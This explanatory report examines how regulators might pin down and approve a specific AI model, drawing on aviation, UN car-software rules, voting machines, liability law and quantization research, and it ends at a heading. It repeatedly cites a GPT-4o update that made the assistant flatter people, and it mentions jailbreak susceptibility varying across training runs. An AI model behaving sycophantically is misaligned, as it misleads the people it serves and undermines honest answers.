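Thousands of Airbus A320 aircraft were recalled in November 2025 because their particular combination of software and hardware was vulnerable to data corruption by radiation. Energetic particles from space can flip bits in a computer's memory, and more of them reach cruising altitude than the ground because there is less atmosphere to block them.

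The fault lay in the design rather than the copying, even though the corrupted data in one computer no longer matched what they should have been. Aircraft are routinely exposed to radiation, so designers have to make sure that the system detects or tolerates corrupted data. Hashing the stored file would have shown a match on every affected aircraft.

The case also shows why it can be a mistake to approve software separately from the hardware that runs it. The weakness came from the combination, and the software and hardware might each have been safe if paired with something else. Approving only the software file could have missed the problem.

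Regulators deal with design faults in aircraft already in service by issuing airworthiness directives, which require owners to take specific action by a deadline if they want to keep flying. Even when the fault is in the design, an airline needs records of individual aircraft to know which ones have the affected software and hardware. If a corrected file took seconds to copy but three hours to install on each aircraft, mechanics would need 15,000 hours to update 5,000 aircraft.

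Directives also affect later projects that reuse the software. The FAA tells companies reusing approved software to check for past directives, reports of trouble in service and unresolved problem reports. If these reveal a weakness in the developer's process, the company must correct the process as well as the software.

### Identifying and updating the software in cars

A car maker can change an approved car overnight by sending it new software over the air. This resembles the way companies update AI models more closely than anything in the FAA's system does. The main international rules are in UN Regulation No. 156 (UN, 2021), which took effect in January 2021. They combine approval of the manufacturer's procedures with a system for identifying the software in each vehicle.

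The manufacturer first needs a certificate for its software update management system, which covers how it checks, delivers, secures and records updates. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, describes an audit-based assessment that includes interviews. The certificate resembles aviation's production certificate because it approves an organization's methods, but it covers more of the product's life. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can check compliance at any time and withdraw it. The authority also tests a vehicle to check that the manufacturer has implemented the measures it documented.

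The regulation provides for an RX Software Identification Number, or RXSWIN. The X stands for the number of another UN regulation. For example, Regulation 79 covers steering, so an R79SWIN identifies the software relevant to a car's steering approval.

Before changing how strongly a car's steering assistance responds, a manufacturer must determine which other systems depend on the steering software, whether the update adds functions or alters those the car had at approval, and whether the original test results still cover the modified car. If the change requires an extension of the approval or a new one, the steering software gets a new number. The manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions covered by each number, before and after the update, with hashes or similar data to verify the software.

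Before sending the update, the manufacturer must list the target vehicles and confirm that the update is compatible with their last known hardware and software. If the installation fails, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. Afterward, anyone with suitable equipment can read the number through the vehicle's standard diagnostic port. Manufacturers that don't store the numbers in the vehicle must declare the vehicle's software versions to the authority and make those readable instead.

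An RXSWIN, unlike a hash, has to change only when the approval does. The register still records the exact files. The regulation also counts a change to configuration parameters as a software update, even if the program stays the same. A similar rule for AI would cover an edit to a system prompt.

The manufacturer makes the initial judgment about what a change affects, which is the weak point. A similar rule would have helped with the sycophantic GPT-4o update only if OpenAI or an auditor had noticed the gap in the release tests. Reading a number from a car is also weaker evidence than examining its files. The manufacturer must protect the numbers against unauthorized changes and be able to verify that they match the installed versions, so an inspector partly relies on those safeguards.

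The EU has been phasing the rules in. Since July 7, 2026, they have applied to new complete vehicles if the manufacturer makes updates after registration that affect approved characteristics. Officials are still working out some basic points, including whether a single authority should issue both the update-system certificate and the vehicle's type approval. Germany proposed this in March 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulations. It had come across a case in which splitting the work between two authorities caused problems with assessment and enforcement. The UK replied that an update system covers a manufacturer's entire organization, so the change would have huge consequences for companies that use several authorities. In May the two countries joined France, Luxembourg and the Netherlands in submitting a proposal on the subject.

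Another difficulty is that type approval traditionally concerns a vehicle when it goes on the market, while an updated car has to comply at later dates too. A May 2026 proposal would let manufacturers seek separate approvals for the software in new cars and the software in cars already on the road. The task force has also discussed which approvals need their own RXSWIN. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, one document proposes that every approval assessed during an update should have one, unless the manufacturer plans no software updates for that system. The same document would drop the requirement to declare software versions again each time they change. These details matter because a regulator that can't connect an approval to a software version will struggle to say which cars the approval covers.

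### Voting machines and slot machines

Car and aircraft regulators can usually assume that operators want the right software on their machines. Election officials and gambling regulators can't assume this as safely, because someone could gain a lot by replacing the software. A modified slot machine might pay out less than the approved odds, and a modified voting machine might miscount. Even though software is trivial to copy, checks on individual machines are important in these fields, mainly to detect deliberate substitution.

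Usually, an independent laboratory first examines a voting system's source code and tests the system. Someone then compiles the approved code under controlled conditions to produce the certified build, which is the set of files that will run on the machines, and records the files' hashes. Officials later hash the files on a particular machine and compare the results with this reference list. Gambling regulators can check a slot machine's program in much the same way, and they can repeat the check on the casino floor without warning.

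The reliability of a hash check depends heavily on who computes the hash. If the machine's own software reports it, that software could be written to return the expected answer regardless of what is installed. It is safer to read the machine's memory with separate equipment that neither the operator nor the manufacturer controls. The reference hashes must also come from a source other than the machine's operator, or an attacker could replace both the files and the hashes they are checked against.

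A comparison of hashes can fail to detect that a machine is running something nobody approved, even when everyone is honest and the hash function is flawless. Suppose a certified build has 500 files, and an official runs a program that hashes each file on the machine and reports any that differ from the list. If one file is missing, the program will hash the other 499, find that they all match and report no differences. A carelessly written program may also skip an extra file that isn't on the list. A sound check also has to confirm that the machine has every file on the list and no others.

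Some files also have no single correct hash. A voting machine needs a ballot definition, which lists the candidates and where their names appear, and this file differs between districts and elections. A mistake in it could credit votes to the wrong candidate even if the machine's program exactly matches the certified build. Election officials therefore run marked test ballots through the machines before voting begins and compare the totals with a known count. This tests a machine as configured for one election, which certification of the original software cannot do.

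## Whether the design of a trained model is its weights, its training recipe or its specification

Hashing a voting machine's files or reading a car's software number is useful only if there is an approved design to compare the result with. For an aircraft, that is the type design. For a trained AI model, there are at least three candidates, and the choice between them determines what counts as a faulty unit.

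The simplest candidate is the weights. Every exact copy then conforms to the design, and manufacturing means copying files.

A regulator could instead treat the training recipe as the design. The recipe is the data, code and settings that a developer uses to produce the weights. Training would then be the manufacturing process. Each run would make one unit, and the units may differ from one another.

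The design could also be a written specification of how the model should behave. Training is then an attempt to build what the document describes, and if the attempt falls short, every copy of the weights departs from the design in the same way.

Whether the sycophantic version of GPT-4o conformed to its design depends on what counts as the design. If the design is the weights, every server running them conformed. If it is the training recipe, the model conformed as long as OpenAI carried out the training as planned, and the recipe was at fault. If it is the specification, meaning OpenAI's description of the assistant it wanted, no copy conformed, because OpenAI hadn't wanted an assistant that flattered people.

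### How each compares with a type design

An inspector can check a wing bracket against its drawing. The drawing might specify a particular alloy and a hole 6.00 mm wide, give or take 0.05 mm. If the hole measures 6.20 mm, the inspector knows that the part is wrong and by how much. An engineer can also use the drawing to calculate what load the bracket will carry.

An inspector can use weights to compare copies of a model, but for little else. If a weight is 0.0173 in the approved file and 0.0174 in a copy, the copy will fail a hash check, but hardly anyone could say whether the change makes the model worse. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in court, where a claimant might have to prove that billions or trillions of "inscrutable numbers" are defective.

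Like a model's weights, aircraft drawings don't state everything about intended behavior, as MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX showed. The FAA judges a design against separate airworthiness standards, so weights could serve as a design if the regulator had a separate standard for model behavior.

An aircraft's type design includes the manufacturing processes that affect structural strength, which supports treating the training recipe as a model's design. But a manufacturer specifies a heat treatment for an alloy because it has evidence that the treatment reliably produces a part of known strength. To treat a training recipe the same way, a developer would need evidence that the recipe reliably produces a model with known behavior.

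A behavior specification records what the developer intended, but it usually has no tolerances. "Don't give dangerous medical advice" has no equivalent of a 0.05 mm tolerance. The specification also doesn't contain instructions for building the model, so it is more like an airworthiness standard than a drawing.

### Repeating a recipe

Training software usually gives the weights random starting values and shuffles the data. A number called the seed determines these random choices, so researchers can rerun a recipe with only the seed changed.

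*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on data held out from training but drawn from the same source. Its example is an epidemic. Early case counts reveal only the growth rate, which equals the transmission rate minus the recovery rate, and the recovery rate is one divided by the length of the illness. A disease with a transmission rate of 0.3 per day that lasts ten days grows at a rate of 0.2 per day. So does one with a rate of 0.7 that lasts two days. A forecaster who has only early case counts can't tell the two apart, but in the standard model about 30% of people have the first disease at its peak and under 5% have the second.

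To look for the same problem in real systems, D'Amour and colleagues trained a model several times, confirmed that the versions did about equally well on the ordinary test, and then gave them harder "stress tests". In one experiment they trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. The ordinary test used photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, and the stress tests used corrupted versions of those photographs as well as ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied settings.

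| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 models |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated images | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

Accuracy on the ordinary test gave little indication of which models would handle corrupted images best. The models also disagreed more often on unfamiliar images. A typical pair gave different answers for about 25% of the ImageNet photographs in the categories it shares with ObjectNet, and for 51% of the ObjectNet photographs.

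The team found related patterns in medical models. Ten versions of a model for detecting eye disease varied more in performance on images from a type of camera absent from their training data than on the ordinary test. Ten versions of a model for identifying skin conditions differed in how their accuracy varied by skin type, although the team calls that analysis exploratory.

They also trained five copies of the language model BERT and fine-tuned each one 20 times. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller set of data. The fine-tuned models scored between 0.87 and 0.90 at judging whether sentences had similar meanings. But the correlation between the models' gender associations for various jobs and the share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A regulator who looked only at the task score would have treated these models as nearly interchangeable.

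Newer language models can also have very similar average scores across seeds. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a three-billion-parameter model averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of benchmarks. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training mostly went the same way whatever the seed, though a few runs were outliers.

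There is some reason to expect less variation between training runs in today's largest models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how far models from different seeds differed in the probabilities they gave to the next piece of text. Late in training, larger models became more alike again, while smaller ones never did. However, the models agreed less reliably on rare words than on common ones, and rare situations are often the ones a safety regulator cares about.

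Models with similar average scores can also disagree about individual cases. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) illustrates this with two models that are each 60% accurate but match on only 20% of their predictions. That is the lowest overlap possible at that accuracy, so the example is better read as an illustration than as a typical result.

Safety scores can also vary with the random seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model repeatedly on the same data with the same settings, and its harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. This was the paper's most extreme case, and randomness in how the model generated its answers may have contributed.

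People who compare models often report only the error from using a limited number of test questions. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs of the fine-tuned models was roughly twice as large as that error. A regulator who tested one run and applied the usual margin of error to the whole recipe would be too confident.

A little randomness is enough to produce this variation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained sets of five models with 300 million parameters each and measured how much their loss, or prediction error, varied. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and additive, the last figure would have been about 0.0105. Five models are too few for precise estimates, but a manufacturer who controlled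 only one source of randomness would apparently eliminate little of the variation.

Models trained from the same recipe can also differ in which requests they refuse. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 small models and found that refusals differed far more between two full training runs of one recipe than between two rounds of safety training on the same base model. It also found that repeating a run with its original seed on different hardware changed the refusals almost as much as using a new seed.

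### Training that anyone can repeat exactly

The same seed can give different weights because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. If a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Different processors split long sums in different ways, and training feeds the result of each step into the next, so small differences can grow.

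*OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a language model whose developers avoided this by making every operation give the same bits on different kinds of hardware. They published the data, the code and a saved copy of the weights for every 100 steps of training. An inspector can load one saved copy, run the next 100 steps on an ordinary computer and check that the result matches the next saved copy exactly.

An inspector could find widespread cheating by repeating only part of the run. Suppose a run has 1,000 such intervals and the developer used undeclared data in 100 of them. Repeating 30 randomly chosen intervals would give about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 100. If the developer had used undeclared data in only one interval, the chance of finding it would be 3%.

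This kind of training is slower. The main matrix calculations for Open-1B ran several times slower than with standard software. *DASH* (2026) reports that making attention, a central operation in language models, repeatable can reduce its speed by up to 37.9%, and presents a scheduling method that recovers some of the lost speed. It also describes repeatable training as increasingly standard in industry. However, results that repeat on one company's machines may not repeat on an inspector's. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) argues that exact reproducibility is a tractable engineering problem.

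If developers made training exactly reproducible, a recipe and a seed together would identify exactly one set of weights, so treating the recipe as the design would give nearly the same results as treating the weights as the design. An inspector could also repeat the training to establish how the developer made the weights, which a hash of the finished file can't show, and this would be a useful counterpart to auditing a factory.

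But the choice of seed would still be arbitrary even if training could be repeated exactly. If a developer happened to choose a seed that produced a model with a dangerous flaw, everyone who followed the recipe would get the same flaw.

### Manufacturing defects and design defects

Product liability law makes a distinction much like aviation's. A manufacturing defect is an error in building the product, and a design defect is an error in its design, as the law firm Anderson Kill explains. The missing bolts on the Alaska Airlines aircraft are an example of a manufacturing defect, and MCAS is an example of a design defect. The two can be hard to distinguish in practice, according to McCarter & English's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability*.

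The label matters in the United States because someone injured by a manufacturing defect generally doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless or that a safer design was available.

There is a reasonable case for calling some of a model's errors manufacturing defects. Nobody chose the error, and the developer may have specified the opposite behavior. The evidence on seeds supports this case, because an error that most other runs of the recipe would not have produced is a bit like a bubble in a casting. The label would also spare an injured person from having to propose a better way to train the model.

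However, a manufacturing defect usually affects only some units. A model's error is in every copy, so there may be no sound copy to compare it with. If the developer followed the training recipe correctly, it's also hard to identify anything that went wrong in production.

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, raises a different objection in an article summarized in The ALI Adviser's *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential statement of US law, defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's design, and so from what the manufacturer evidently intended, and it applies the same idea to malfunctions. This works for an airbag, which is designed to inflate under specific physical conditions. An airbag that meets those specifications has not malfunctioned, even if a passenger still gets hurt.

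AI developers often express safety measures as outcomes, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". Every crash or harmful output then departs from what the developer intended, even if the design was careful and the failure unavoidable. Geistfeld calls the result a "perfection tax" on safety measures. It could presumably also encourage developers to promise less.

He would ask instead whether the safety measure performed more dangerously than consumers would expect. Consumers who have been adequately warned don't expect zero risk, so a single failure wouldn't automatically be a malfunction. Other scholars have suggested judging an AI system by its average performance rather than by individual failures.

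A certification scheme would have the same trouble if it treated an absolute specification as the design, because no current model would conform to it. A specification could instead state a permitted rate, such as one harmful answer per 10,000 medical questions. Checking that rate would take about 30,000 representative questions without a harmful answer, by the same arithmetic used for the Sizewell B reactor.

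American courts have not had to settle the question, because the best-known claims concern design. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed a product liability claim to proceed against the developer of a chatbot that had allegedly contributed to a child's suicide. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court said that the app could be a product and that the claims rested on design defects. The decision doesn't establish that the app was defective. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) points out that courts are applying terms such as "defect" and "design choices" that they have already had to interpret in social media cases.

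The label matters less under European law because the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) applies a single test. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. AI systems count as products even if customers only access them online. The directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. As of June 2026, only Hungary had adopted the necessary national law, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*.

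Under the directive's introductory text, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes, so a developer can't escape liability by arguing that nobody designed the error. Injured people must normally prove the defect, but courts must presume one if an obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary use. The directive's example is a glass bottle that explodes. Few chatbot mistakes will be that obvious, but courts must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult.

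Developers have a defense if scientific knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the developer knew, so a developer that hadn't run an available test would probably not qualify. Member states can withhold this defense in some circumstances.

### Fine-tunes, new versions and second runs

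The choice of design gives different answers when a company changes a model or trains it again.

| | Weights as the design | Recipe as the design | Specification as the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned derivative | New design | New design, because the recipe has another step | New unit, unless the company also changes the specification |
| New version under the same product name | New design | New unit if the developer only repeated the recipe, otherwise a new design | New unit |
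| Two runs of one recipe | Two designs | Two units of one design | Two units, which may depart from the design in different ways |

The most workable arrangement is probably to approve a particular set of weights, test them against a behavior specification and keep the training recipe as a record of how the developer made them. The FAA approves aircraft designs in a fairly similar way. A model's error would then normally be a design fault, since the approved weights would contain it.

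A company that fine-tunes another developer's model would be in a similar position to an applicant for a supplemental type certificate and couldn't rely on the original approval alone. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* found that the fine-tuned model was substantially more harmful than the base model in every case tested.

Under the EU directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it is treated as the manufacturer. The company can avoid liability by proving that the harm relates to a part its modification didn't affect. That's a sensible rule for a car whose airbag fails after somebody replaces the brakes. But fine-tuning can change any of a model's weights, so it would be much harder to show that a particular behavior was unaffected. Some methods leave the original weights alone and add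 a small set of new ones, but the output still depends on both.

Developers often replace a model's weights without changing the product's name, though they may identify each version by date and call it a snapshot. Approving the name "GPT-4o" would have covered both the sycophantic version and the earlier one that OpenAI restored. Approving specific weights would have distinguished the two, but it would also require a new decision for every minor correction. Aviation's division into major and minor changes could reduce that work. The number of altered weights would be a poor guide to which changes were major, because changing every weight slightly might have no noticeable effect, while changing a few might matter a lot.

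The EU directive makes a somewhat similar distinction. A product remains the same product after an ordinary update, but a substantial modification creates a new one when the developer makes the change, which restarts a ten-year limit on claims. Releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

Two runs of one recipe need separate tests, even if their average scores match. A test of one run gives some evidence about the other, but much weaker evidence than it gives about an exact copy. The directive's introductory text says that a court should be able to find a product defective without examining it if another product from the same production series has already been proven defective. This is meant for products that raise especially high safety expectations, such as life-sustaining medical devices. Exact copies of a model would fit this idea well, and models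 from separate runs less well, given how much refusals can vary, as Chang and colleagues found.

Developers also choose which training runs to release. If a developer trains five models and submits the one with the best safety score, that model was probably a little lucky, so its score will tend to be better than its true performance. A regulator could correct for this by retesting the chosen weights on questions the developer hadn't used to choose them.

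## Quantization: when a compressed copy becomes a different model

The company running a model might not use the exact weights that a regulator approved. Providers often quantize the model first, storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, mainly to cut costs. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, 70 at 8 bits and about 35 at 4 bits, so the quantized versions need fewer chips. With less data to read, they can also answer faster, because the chips must read weights from memory for each token (a word or part of a word) the model writes.

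A quantized file always fails a hash check against the original, so a regulator needs another way to decide whether it still counts as a copy.

### How rounding works

The simplest method replaces each weight with a small whole number and keeps one scale for converting the whole numbers back. For a group of weights w and a length of b bits:

- scale: s = max|w| / (2^(b−1) − 1)
- stored integer: q = round(w / s)
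- recovered weight: s × q

With 4 bits, the stored integers run from −7 to 7. Suppose a group contains the weights 0.70, −0.31, 0.06 and −0.02. The largest is 0.70, so the scale is 0.70 / 7 = 0.1. The model multiplies the weights by the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, respectively, and adds the results.

| Weight | Weight / 0.1 | Stored integer | Recovered weight | Input | Original product | New product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
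| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| −0.31 | −3.1 | −3 | −0.3 | 2 | −0.62 | −0.60 |
| 0.06 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| −0.02 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | −0.08 | 0 |
| Sum | | | | | 0.18 | 0.40 |

A language model scores every possible next token and, in the simplest setting, writes the one with the highest score. If this sum is one token's score and another token scores 0.30, the original model writes the other token and the quantized model doesn't. Each later token depends on the ones before it, so one changed token can lead to a different answer. With 8 bits, the scale would be about 0.0055 and the sum about 0.176, which is too close to the original sum to change which token scores higher.

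Rounding each weight to the nearest step isn't always best. If an engineer rounded 0.06 down to 0 instead of up to 0.1, the sum would be 0.10, closer to 0.18 than 0.40 is. Many methods therefore run sample text through the model and choose the integers that keep its outputs close to the original's. Two engineers who use the same method and number of bits can still produce different files if they choose different samples.

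Unusually large weights increase rounding error too. If the group above also contained a weight of 7.0, the scale would be 1.0 and the three smallest weights would round to 0. Engineers limit this error by giving each small group of weights, often 128, its own scale.

### What providers compress, and when

A provider can round activations and the key-value (KV) cache as well as weights. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes from each input. The KV cache holds results for the text so far, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. Researchers write the number of bits used for each as a code. For example, *RECAP* (2026) compares W4A4KV4, which uses 4 bits for all three, with W4A8KV4, which uses 8 bits for the activations.

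Quantizing the weights produces a new file, which a regulator can test and hash, but rounding of activations and the cache usually happens while the model runs. Two providers can therefore run the same file, with the same hash, at different precision. An approval would have to list the precision settings as well as the file, much as the UN's rules for cars count a change to configuration parameters as a software update.

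Providers can compress a model after training, and the obvious standard of comparison is then the 16-bit original. They can also use quantization-aware training, which continues training with the rounding applied so that the weights adapt to it. This changes the model in ways that rounding alone would not.

Developers can also train models in low precision from the start. *QUASAR* (2026) cites a 2025 paper on doing this in NVFP4, a 4-bit format. If a developer trains, tests and releases a model in 4 bits, the 4-bit file is the reference for checking other versions. If another company later converted that file to 16 bits, the 16-bit version would need checking. A regulator therefore can't identify the approved design from the number of bits alone.

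### Equal scores and different answers

The usual way to check a compressed model is to compare its accuracy with the original's. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues showed why this can mislead in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024). They counted "flips", answers that change from correct to incorrect or vice versa. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. If compression makes 50 correct answers incorrect and 50 incorrect answers correct, the score is still 60%, although 10% of the answers have flipped.

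Across six quantization schemes and seven tests, accuracy stayed within 2% of the 16-bit original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. One scheme, with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, flipped almost none. The experiments mostly used older models, Llama 2 and Yi, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

Gains and losses nearly cancel, even though a random change to a multiple-choice answer is more likely to land on a wrong option than the right one, because models tend to be less sure when they are wrong and rounding changes close calls more easily. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the largest Llama 2 model gave its first choice a probability that was on average 0.76 higher than its second when it was right and 0.43 higher when it was wrong. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of this model's correct answers and 13.2% of its incorrect ones, some of which became correct.

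A customer might reasonably not care about flips that cancel out, but a regulator has more reason to care because its evidence comes from tests of the original. If many answers have changed, those tests are weaker evidence about the compressed version, even if the average score is the same. Dutta and colleagues also found that models with many flips did significantly worse in open-ended conversations, as judged by GPT-4.

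The same experiments show that the number of bits is a poor guide to how much quantization changes a model's answers. Two schemes used 8 bits for both the weights and the activations of Yi-34B, but one changed 1.6% of its correct MMLU answers and the other changed 36.4%. Dutta and colleagues ran the two in different software, so the rounding method may not be the only cause. Still, a rule that allowed any 8-bit version would have accepted both.

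### Harder tests at 8, 4 and 3 bits

More recent work looks at reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) tested such models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and programming. It found no loss of accuracy with 8-bit weights and activations, or with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, but a significant risk of loss at lower precision.

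*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) gives a more detailed picture. It uses two common methods, GPTQ, which adjusts the remaining weights to make up for each rounding error, and AWQ, which protects the weights that matter most to the activations. These are one model's scores, in percent:

| Version | Competition mathematics (AIME) | School word problems (GSM8K) | Science (GPQA) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Average of five tests |
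|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 45.6 | 91.1 | 50.0 | 37.7 | 63.5 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 45.6 | 91.1 | 58.1 | 38.4 | 65.2 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 43.3 | 90.6 | 47.5 | 36.2 | 62.2 |
| GPTQ, 3-bit | 30.0 | 90.1 | 41.9 | 27.2 | 56.0 |
| AWQ, 3-bit | 30.0 | 90.4 | 48.0 | 26.9 | 57.3 |

The 4-bit versions score about as well as the original. GPTQ's apparent improvement comes mainly from the science test and could easily be luck. At 3 bits, the model loses a third of its score in competition mathematics but only about one point on the school problems. A regulator who tested only the school problems would have approved it.

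*Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) also found that losses grow with task difficulty and that small models suffer more. Even on the school problems, its quantized models declined by 7.16% on average, much worse than the result above. This suggests that a number of bits that is safe for one model may be unsafe for another.

Findings differ on whether quantization makes a model's output longer. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* found no increase in length, while the 3-bit versions in the 2026 comparison produced about 22% more text than the original. A penalty that shortened the quantized versions' output by 5% to 13% caused no clear loss of accuracy. Extra length could matter if the deployer cuts answers off at a fixed limit.

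A better quantization method can raise a compressed model's scores considerably without using more bits. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, Qwen3-8B scored 52.1% on the 2025 AIME using an earlier method and 61.3% using the method in *CodeQuant2* (2026). The exam has only 30 problems, so the gain is about three problems.

*ThinkBit* (2026) compares versions of Qwen3 models that use at most 2.6 bits per parameter. At 1.7 billion parameters, a version made with quantization-aware training scored 73.0 on mathematics problems, while a rival called Ternary Bonsai scored 46.4. But Ternary Bonsai kept more of the model's ability on tests that didn't involve reasoning. It is hard to say which copy is better without knowing what people will use it for.

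Mathematics and programming scores are popular partly because a computer can mark the answers. They are weak evidence about how a model handles long documents, less common languages or dangerous requests, which are each worth testing separately. Errors in a 4-bit cache could matter more in a long document, because the model keeps reusing the stored values. If rounding mostly changes close decisions, the refusals most at risk are those the original model only just made. Average accuracy might not reveal either problem.

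### Exact and approximate replication in aviation

Aviation engineers face a similar question when they move a trained model from the computers used to train it to an aircraft's onboard computer. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), addresses this question for systems in which people keep a large role.

EASA sorts changes made after training by their effect on the model's behavior. The applicant sets tolerances in advance for how far the onboard model's outputs may differ from the trained model's. If an optimization keeps the outputs within those tolerances, the applicant can make it during implementation. Otherwise, the applicant must take it back to the training stage and include it in the tests there. EASA gives quantization as an example of an optimization that may affect behavior. But it also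 lets the applicant choose the arithmetic, such as a fixed-point format, during implementation, so the same kind of change can belong to either stage.

The applicant must also check that the conversion hasn't harmed the properties the model is supposed to keep, and run the onboard version on the test data. If the applicant later moves an approved model to a different computer, it can reuse most of its earlier evidence about data and training, but it must meet all the implementation objectives again.

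The industry bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for learned models, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation*, Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti (2023) wrote that the standard's main aim for implementation is to reproduce the trained model exactly on the aircraft's hardware. They considered ordinary deployment software a blocking point for highly safety-critical uses because it can make small changes of its own, such as quantizing some calculations on the fly.

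Conversion can change a model even without rounding. Keras and PyTorch, two software frameworks for training models, both let engineers pad the edges of an image before a common operation. Keras pads only the right and bottom edges, while PyTorch pads opposite edges equally. An engineer who copied the weights perfectly but assumed the two settings were equivalent would get a different model.

Exact replication is possible if engineers specify the arithmetic completely. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports a language model that gave bit-identical scores on ARM and x86 processors. It also reports that an integer version of an image model and the ordinary version outlined an object in a test image identically across all 65,536 pixels, although their raw scores differed by up to 0.049. The integer version was therefore only an approximate copy of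 the ordinary one, even though its arithmetic allows exact replication on other machines.

Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, consider exact replication quite a hard constraint and propose a margin of error instead. They base the margin on the gap between the trained model's performance and the requirement. In one example, a model that estimates an aircraft's weight had a largest error of 0.55 on the test data, and the designer allowed 1.0. If the onboard version's output never differs from the trained model's by more than 0.44, its error can't exceed 0.99, so it still meets the requirement.

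Other requirements left less room. The designer wanted the estimates to explain at least 83% of the variation in the true values, and the trained model managed 84.1%. Valot and colleagues calculated that the two versions could then differ by no more than 0.008. They tried several number formats on 4,288 test cases:

| Number format | Largest difference from the trained model | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
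| 32-bit floating point | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | 0.003 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (BF16) | 0.02 | No |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | Yes |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | No |

BF16 failed even though it has as many bits as FP16 and a 14-bit format passed. BF16 uses more of its bits to cover a wide range of sizes, which leaves fewer for precision.

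The test is cautious, because a single case outside the margin fails a format even if the model would still meet every requirement. It can also miss a larger difference on an input nobody tried. But it is very practical, because the person comparing the two versions doesn't need to know the right answers. Under this test, a model that only just meets its requirement has no room for rounding.

None of this is settled practice yet. In August 2025, slides for SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) set a publication target of June 2026, with about 1,800 comments from a first ballot still to address. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of December 31. The first issue will cover only models that learn from labeled examples and stop learning before deployment, and will exclude the two most critical levels of function. It would not cover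 today's chatbots, which developers usually also train by reinforcement learning.

EASA published its proposed specifications for trustworthy AI on November 10, 2025, according to the Czech aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* describes them as a first step, with a second proposal due in 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation.

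*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports a different concern from the FAA, which is that the draft joint standard focuses on how developers build a model and gives too little attention to evaluating what they deploy. For quantization, the FAA's position seems stronger, since the results above depend so much on the particular model, method and task.

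### Deciding whether a quantized version needs its own approval

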